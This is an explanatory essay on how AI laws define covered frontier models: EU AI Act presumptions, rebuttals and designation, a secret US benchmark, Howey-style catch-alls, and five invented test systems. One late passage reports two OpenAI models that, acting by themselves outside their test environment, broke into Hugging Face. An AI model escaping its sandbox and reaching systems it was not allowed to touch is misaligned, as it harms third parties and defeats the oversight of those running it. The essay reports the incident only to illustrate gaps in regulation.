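Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the EU AI Act turns "systemic risk" into a flexible but uncertain legal category. That is a fair description of the phrase itself, but the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, which removes most of the uncertainty for developers over that threshold. The criticism applies more to developers below it, because the Commission can designate their models, although a designation takes effect only through a decision addressed to the developer.

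### What a secret test means for a developer

Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, a classified benchmark determines which models count as "covered frontier models". WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, notes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and that officials will share results with developers only "as appropriate". A developer may ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, but the order sets no deadline for a reply. The developer would struggle to challenge the answer because the evidence is classified.

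Suppose a company plans to release a model in March and asks in January whether the law covers it. It may not have an answer by March. If the answer is yes but comes without reasons, the company cannot tell whether to change its training data, its safeguards or nothing before building the next model.

The framework is voluntary, so it imposes no penalty that a court could strike down. But according to the same blog, a covered model is a strong candidate for export controls, which are binding. The secret label could therefore matter in practice even though it has no legal force of its own.

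Some secrecy is defensible. The US tax authority does not publish the formula it uses to choose returns for audit, and this causes little unfairness because anyone can read the tax law. A classified test of models' hacking abilities could similarly help officials choose which models to examine, but the secrecy is much harder to defend when the result also determines what a developer must do.

### Getting an answer in advance

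Regulators in other fields have ways to settle doubtful cases before anyone breaks the law. In a no-action letter, an agency's staff tell a company that they would not recommend enforcement action against its plan, as the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff told TurnKey Jet. Such a letter is quick, but it does not bind the commissioners or stop private lawsuits. An advance ruling is firmer. For example, the US tax authority will apply a private ruling to the taxpayer who requested it if the taxpayer described the facts accurately. The Commerce Department classifies products for exporters on request, and its regulations set a 14-day deadline for an answer. Executive Order 14409 offers developers a similar process without a deadline.

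A safe harbor lets companies know that a law does not cover them without having to ask. The state compute thresholds work this way in practice, because a developer that stays below 10^26 operations knows that the frontier laws do not apply. Developers that stay below the EU's threshold do not have that guarantee.

Published guidance reaches everyone at once, but it is only as useful as it is clear. The Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI left banks arguing about whether the definition covered logistic regression.

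Individual rulings should suit frontier AI better than they suited crypto, because a regulator might deal with a few dozen developers, whereas crypto already had thousands of tokens. The regulator could publish each ruling with the trade secrets removed so that others could learn from it. Because models change often, a ruling would have to cover later versions within stated limits, such as a maximum amount of further training.

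Arnold and Bernardo suggest that some duties could end for a covered model after it has been used for months without contributing to the risk in question, or once people have stopped using it. This would address over-inclusion one model at a time, without raising the threshold for other models.

### Definitions that update themselves

Some legal definitions change in scope without anyone rewriting them. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a "new" chemical substance is one that is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) list of known substances. A company must notify the agency at least 90 days before making a new substance and wait for its decision. Once production begins, the substance joins the list and no longer counts as new.

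The list also gives fair notice, even though part of it is confidential to protect trade secrets. A company that genuinely intends to make a substance can ask the EPA whether the confidential part includes it. This is a useful precedent for any AI test that has to stay secret.

But being on the list does not mean that a chemical is safe. The original list included roughly 62,000 substances already in commerce, whether or not anyone had tested them. Regulators making a similar list for AI would be tempted to accept every model already on the market. They would also have to decide what to list, because two models with different parameters can have the same abilities. If they listed abilities instead of models, the first model that could help an amateur make a chemical weapon would count as new, but the next one would not, though it would be just as dangerous.

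A compute threshold can also rise automatically if the law ties it to the largest training run so far. The Centre for the Governance of AI forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would grow each year. If Grok 4's training run, estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, were the largest so far, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, between the European and American figures.

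A threshold that rises with the largest training runs keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it drops older models that may still be dangerous and misses efficient small ones. It also makes a developer's duties depend on the size of a rival's training run, which the rival probably keeps private. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and publish the resulting threshold each January, so developers could plan the year's training around it.

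## What would a Howey-style test for AI look like, and would it work?

A legal definition needs fewer updates if it includes a catch-all, as US securities law does with the phrase "investment contract." An AI law could copy that structure. It would name the clear cases, set a rebuttable presumption that certain others are covered, and add a catch-all for systems that nobody foresaw. It would also exclude products that need no regulation.

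Clear cases are harder to name in AI than in finance. Ordinary stock has features that anyone can read in a document, such as dividends and votes, and these are much the same across companies. AI models have no such standard form. The closest substitute is a compute threshold, so in an AI law the list of clear cases and the presumption would largely merge.

The presumption could follow *Reves*, in which the Supreme Court treated a note as a security unless it strongly resembled one on a list of exceptions. Even without a statute, judges could use compute in a similar way. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a court in a damages case might treat a model's training compute as a sign that its developer could have foreseen the harm.

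The European Commission has begun something like the judges' list of exceptions. Its 2025 guidelines give examples of models that exceed its 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models but fall outside the category because they do only one job, such as sharpening images or filling in damaged parts of them.

### How the EU combines a presumption with a catch-all

Articles 51 and 52 of the EU's AI Act come closest to the securities structure. The strictest duties on general-purpose models depend on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* contrasts this with the interim threshold in President Biden's executive order. The EU's threshold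 is sufficient but not necessary, whereas a general-purpose model had to pass 10^26 FLOP to come under the order's reporting duties.

On paper, the capability test also applies to models below the compute threshold, without any decision by the European Commission. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best models would fall into the category at once. In practice this has little effect, because Article 51 requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" for measuring capabilities, and the Commission has not yet specified them. Its guidelines acknowledge that until it does, a developer can be required to report a model only on the basis of compute figures.

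The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a developer that reports a model argue at the same time that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The guidelines call for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, and strongly recommend adding details such as the model's size, data and training methods. The developer must supply the evidence, which must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission sends the developer a draft of its decision and lets it respond. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must report again when the facts change substantially.

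Safeguards do not help a developer rebut the presumption. The Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk, which its developer must keep managing. Under *Reves*, by contrast, collateral or insurance could help take a note outside securities law. The stricter approach suits AI better because users often find ways around a model's safeguards, whereas a borrower cannot easily remove the collateral from a loan.

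The EU's test also differs from *Howey* because it compares each model with its rivals, while *Howey* assesses each deal on its own. The Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to rise as the best models improve, so a dangerous model might stop qualifying once others overtake it.

The Act is inconsistent about whether overtaken models can lose their classification. If the Commission has designated a model, its developer can request a reassessment after six months by giving new reasons. Article 52 gives no such right to a developer whose model was classified under the compute presumption. That developer makes its case when it reports the model, usually before newer models have overtaken it.

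### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven things to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences
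- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

The annex gives these criteria no weights, and *Recital 111* of the Act calls for an "overall assessment". This resembles the four-factor test judges use to decide whether a note is a security. A model's reach is comparable to how widely a seller distributes its notes, and the Act presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

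Reach is a useful measure for harms that grow with the number of users, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. It is much less useful for chemical weapons, because one user is enough to cause the harm. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that the setting in which people use a model is typically too weak an indicator of risk to define the category alone. The Commission's research centre has published a separate study of reach by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

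The Act is fairer to developers than *Howey* in that they do not have to guess how officials will weigh the seven criteria for designating a model. A seller who honestly misjudges the *Howey* test is still liable for failing to register. Under the Act, a developer whose model the Commission designates has the extra duties only from the day the Commission informs it. A developer that passes 10^25 FLOP has duties immediately and can be fined for not reporting the model. It bears the risk of miscalculating, but it can work out its own compute.

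A designation may come too late. The developer may have published the model's parameters before the Commission's letter arrives, and nobody can recall every copy.

The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on rebuttals since August 2025, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have announced any designation or accepted rebuttal. Nor does it appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. Sixteen months without a public decision proves little, since the Howey test came thirteen years after the Securities Act. But without public decisions, nobody outside the Commission can tell how strong the evidence for a rebuttal must be, or how dangerous a small model must look before the Commission designates it.

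### What a catch-all might say

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any bill:

> "Covered system" also means any AI model, or combination of models and tools, that could substantially help a person of ordinary skill and modest means to kill many people or shut down essential services, or that could do either without instruction. The definition applies regardless of the system's technique, size, price or name. Safeguards that a user could remove do not count.

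Like the parts of the Howey test, each phrase excludes something. The named harms exclude hiring software and deepfake apps, which laws governing how AI is used handle better. "Ordinary skill and modest means" excludes a model that only a national weapons laboratory could exploit. "Substantially help" excludes a search engine that finds a chemistry textbook.

The test needs a baseline for "substantially", and the obvious one is what the same person could do without the system. That baseline has to exclude other AI models. Otherwise, once anyone could download one dangerous model, the law would not cover later ones, since they would add little to the help already available.

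The clause covers combinations because models that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. It also applies before a sale, so that it includes accidents inside a laboratory. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model would miss some of these, because it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

The wording is still vague. Experts could disagree about "modest means" as easily as judges have disagreed about a "common enterprise", so a regulator would have to publish examples and a testing budget. A criminal penalty attached directly to this clause would be open to the same constitutional challenge as the proposed ban on superintelligence.

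### Five invented systems

The table applies five tests to five invented systems, assuming that the law aims to prevent the harms named in the illustrative clause. The technique test covers anything that uses machine learning. The compute test covers any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer test covers AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The capability test covers systems that show dangerous skills in official tests. Under the layered test, the law is presumed to cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but developers can rebut that presumption. The layered test also includes the catch-all.

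| Invented system | Technique | Compute | Developer | Capability | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak chatbot: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, developer earns $2 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered until rebutted |
| Distilled model with strong hacking skills: 8 × 10^24 FLOP, developer earns $40 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered by the catch-all |
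| Biology model that can design toxins: 2 × 10^24 FLOP, developer earns $10 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if officials test biology | Covered by the catch-all |
| Hacking agent built from three models: 9, 4 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP, developer earns $700 million | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered if officials test the whole agent | Covered by the catch-all |
| Open-weight model that can help make weapons: 4 × 10^25 FLOP, developer earns $60 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered by the presumption |

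Given its aim, the law should cover the four dangerous systems but not the weak chatbot. The technique test covers those four, but only because it covers nearly everything, including spam filters.

The chatbot's developer spent heavily on poor training methods, and free models trained with a hundredth of the compute perform better. Under the layered test, it would submit benchmark scores and drop out of coverage once the regulator accepted them. The Commission's guidelines could make this harder, because they treat the amount by which a model exceeds the threshold as part of the evidence, and this model used 30 times the threshold of 10^25. That approach counts most heavily against developers whose compute most overstates what their models can do.

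The small hacking model was trained on the answers of a rival's frontier model, so its own training compute stays below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission could consider designating it, but would first have to notice it. If the rival had distilled the small model itself, that model might have inherited the frontier model's legal status. The guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's development, and mention distillation among the techniques that make the boundary unclear.

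Few existing laws would cover the biology model. It cannot hold a conversation or write code, so the EU would probably not classify it as general-purpose, which would rule out designation however dangerous its designs were. President Biden's order would have covered it through its lower threshold for biology. The illustrative clause covers it because the clause applies according to what a model can help someone do.

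The agent splits a task among its three models, tries thousands of approaches and keeps whatever works. Its developer uses a great deal of inference but trains nothing. Training the three models took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is above the EU's threshold, but each model alone falls below it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute of several models is added together when a developer merges their parameters into one model. The agent's models pass messages but remain separate, so their compute probably would not be added together.

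Covering combinations is a problem because anyone can assemble an agent. Read literally, the illustrative clause could cover thousands of hobbyists who download three models and connect them. A law could limit the duties to those who supply an agent to other people or run it on a large scale, but that would leave out a criminal group that builds one for itself. Criminal law already covers an attack by such a group, but it usually applies later than these duties would.

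The open-weight model is the best argument for a compute presumption. Its developer is funded by investors and earns too little to meet the revenue test. Under a capability test, officials would have to finish testing before the developer published the model, while the presumption applies before training starts. Under the AI Act, a model with systemic risk also loses the exemptions available to other open-source models.

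These cases were chosen to be hard. Most of today's leading models are large and capable and come from companies with high revenue, so nearly every test covers them. The choice of number still matters, because raising the table's compute threshold to the 10^26 used in American state laws would leave only one of the five systems covered, the harmless chatbot.

The table may also make the layered test look better than it is. For the hacking model, the biology model and the agent, the layered test gives the same result as the capability test, and officials would need the same measurements. It adds advance notice for large models and a legal basis for acting against small ones once someone discovers they are dangerous.

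### Where the comparison with securities holds

The strongest similarity is that sellers of investments and developers of AI both redesign their products quickly and know more about them than the regulator does. An AI developer can change a model's size, data and training method between releases, so a definition tied to any of those details is easy to evade.

To escape a functional test, a developer has to give up the feature the law is about. If it escapes the illustrative clause by training a model not to give anyone useful help with weapons, the law has achieved its aim. Securities law works partly the same way, since a promoter who really hands control of a business to the buyers no longer needs to make disclosures about managing it. The advantage shrinks if the developer only hides the ability and someone else can recover it with a little fine-tuning.

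A catch-all test also need not decide most cases. *Howey* matters mainly for new products. If a compute presumption covered the large AI systems, a catch-all would matter mainly for small or unusual ones.

The comparison is still an argument by analogy, because no court has yet applied a catch-all of this kind to an AI model. Three differences between the fields weaken the analogy.

### A sale is visible and a capability may not be

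An investment contract involves a buyer and an offer. The judges in Howey could examine the sales pitch, the deeds and the service contracts. The payphone company hid its fraud, but anyone could read its promise of 14% a year. A dangerous capability leaves no such record, and the developer may not know about it. According to *Recital 111*, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better only after its release.

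A catch-all can deal with some of this if the law requires developers to run specified tests before releasing a model. It could also hold them responsible for what those tests would have shown, so that a company that skipped them could not plead ignorance. The duty would have to apply to small developers as well, which weakens one of the main attractions of compute thresholds. An inexpensive screening test for every model above, say, 10^23 FLOP might be an acceptable compromise, but it would still miss abilities that appear only with better tools or more inference.

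Regulators can also examine models directly. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. However, its unit for this work has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, or nine per staff member, not counting newer releases.

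An incident that summer showed how much officials still depend on companies for information. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting by themselves outside the test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described such incidents as the first test of the new powers. OpenAI was already a large, well-known developer, so the problem was not how the law defined a covered system. Officials would be even less likely to hear about a similar incident at a company they didn't know about.

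### Courts can return money but cannot undo an attack

Courts usually decide whether something is a security after it has been sold, and a buyer who wins can often get the money back. Long delays, like the one in the Ripple case, are expensive but bearable. Nobody can reverse the release of a pathogen, so a catch-all definition enforced through lawsuits after the event would fail in the cases that matter most.

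This objection understates how much securities law does in advance. The duty to register applies before a public offer, and in the Telegram case the SEC won a court order before the tokens reached the public. An AI regulator could seek similar orders to block a system's release.

The Commission's new powers go further than a lawsuit for damages. It can require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can also evaluate models before release. For the open-weight developer in the table, a €15 million fine would be at least a quarter of a year's revenue.

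These powers work best on models that stay on a company's own servers, where a withdrawal order can take full effect. For a model that anyone can download, the order has to come before publication. But a developer below the EU's threshold has no duty to wait for one, because the Commission acts only after it becomes concerned about the model. A catch-all meant to prevent disasters would therefore need a notice period. A developer whose own tests show one of the listed abilities would have to tell the regulator and wait a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, before publishing the model's parameters.

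A regulator that objected to an AI model on the last day before release would waste the developer's work, just as Telegram's late defeat wasted Telegram's. The regulator should instead notify the developer when the first worrying result appears.

### Howey rests on decades of cases

Lawyers can advise clients on the Howey test because courts have applied it for eighty years. An AI catch-all would start with no case law, leaving developers worse off than sellers of crypto tokens, who had earlier cases to argue from.

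Private lawsuits produced much of the case law. Of the five Supreme Court cases that settled the main questions, the SEC brought *Howey* and *Edwards*, while residents, buyers of a business and holders of notes brought *Forman*, *Landreth* and *Reves* to recover money they had lost. If a model could help with an attack but has not done so, nobody has a loss to sue over.

Complaints can take over some of this role. Yicai reports that the EU now has complaint channels for the public, for companies that build on someone else's model, and for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. The panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a model below the threshold. Whistleblowers and scientists are the most promising sources, because they may know what a model can do. The other complainants rarely will, and none of them stands to recover money.

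The lack of case law is easier to fix, because a regulator can create precedents without waiting for a lawsuit. The Commission has to give reasons when it accepts or rejects a developer's argument, but the public list required by Article 52 only has to name the models. If the Commission published a summary of its reasons with trade secrets removed, later developers could see which benchmark scores persuaded it, and a few dozen such decisions would guide them better than a decade of occasional lawsuits.

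### What should happen when the catch-all applies

The broad wording also gives officials wide discretion. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that an overly broad definition could let unelected officials decide which models to regulate. A new administration could reinterpret "substantially help" as freely as the SEC reinterpreted the Howey test for crypto.

A presumption written into the statute limits the damage officials could do by applying the test too narrowly or too broadly. Officials who disliked regulation could ignore the biology model in the table, but the open-weight model would remain covered unless they found grounds to accept a rebuttal. Officials who wanted to extend the law to ordinary chatbots would have to show that each one could help someone cause one of the named harms, and the developer could challenge their decision in court.

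The consequences of falling under the catch-all matter as much as its wording. An AI law could at first require the developer only to report the model and submit it for testing, a much lighter burden than the refunds that sellers of unregistered securities may owe. The full duties would apply if the regulator confirmed the danger.

Under that arrangement, a cautious developer that misjudged its case would face some paperwork and a few weeks' delay. The regulator would need a deadline for its answer, like the 14 days the Commerce Department has for classifying exports, or the delay could become a ban nobody had voted for. If the deadline passed, a company offering access through its own servers could go ahead, because it could still withdraw the model later. An open-weight developer cannot withdraw a model once it is released, so there is a case for making it wait longer, even though such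 developers are often least able to bear the delay.
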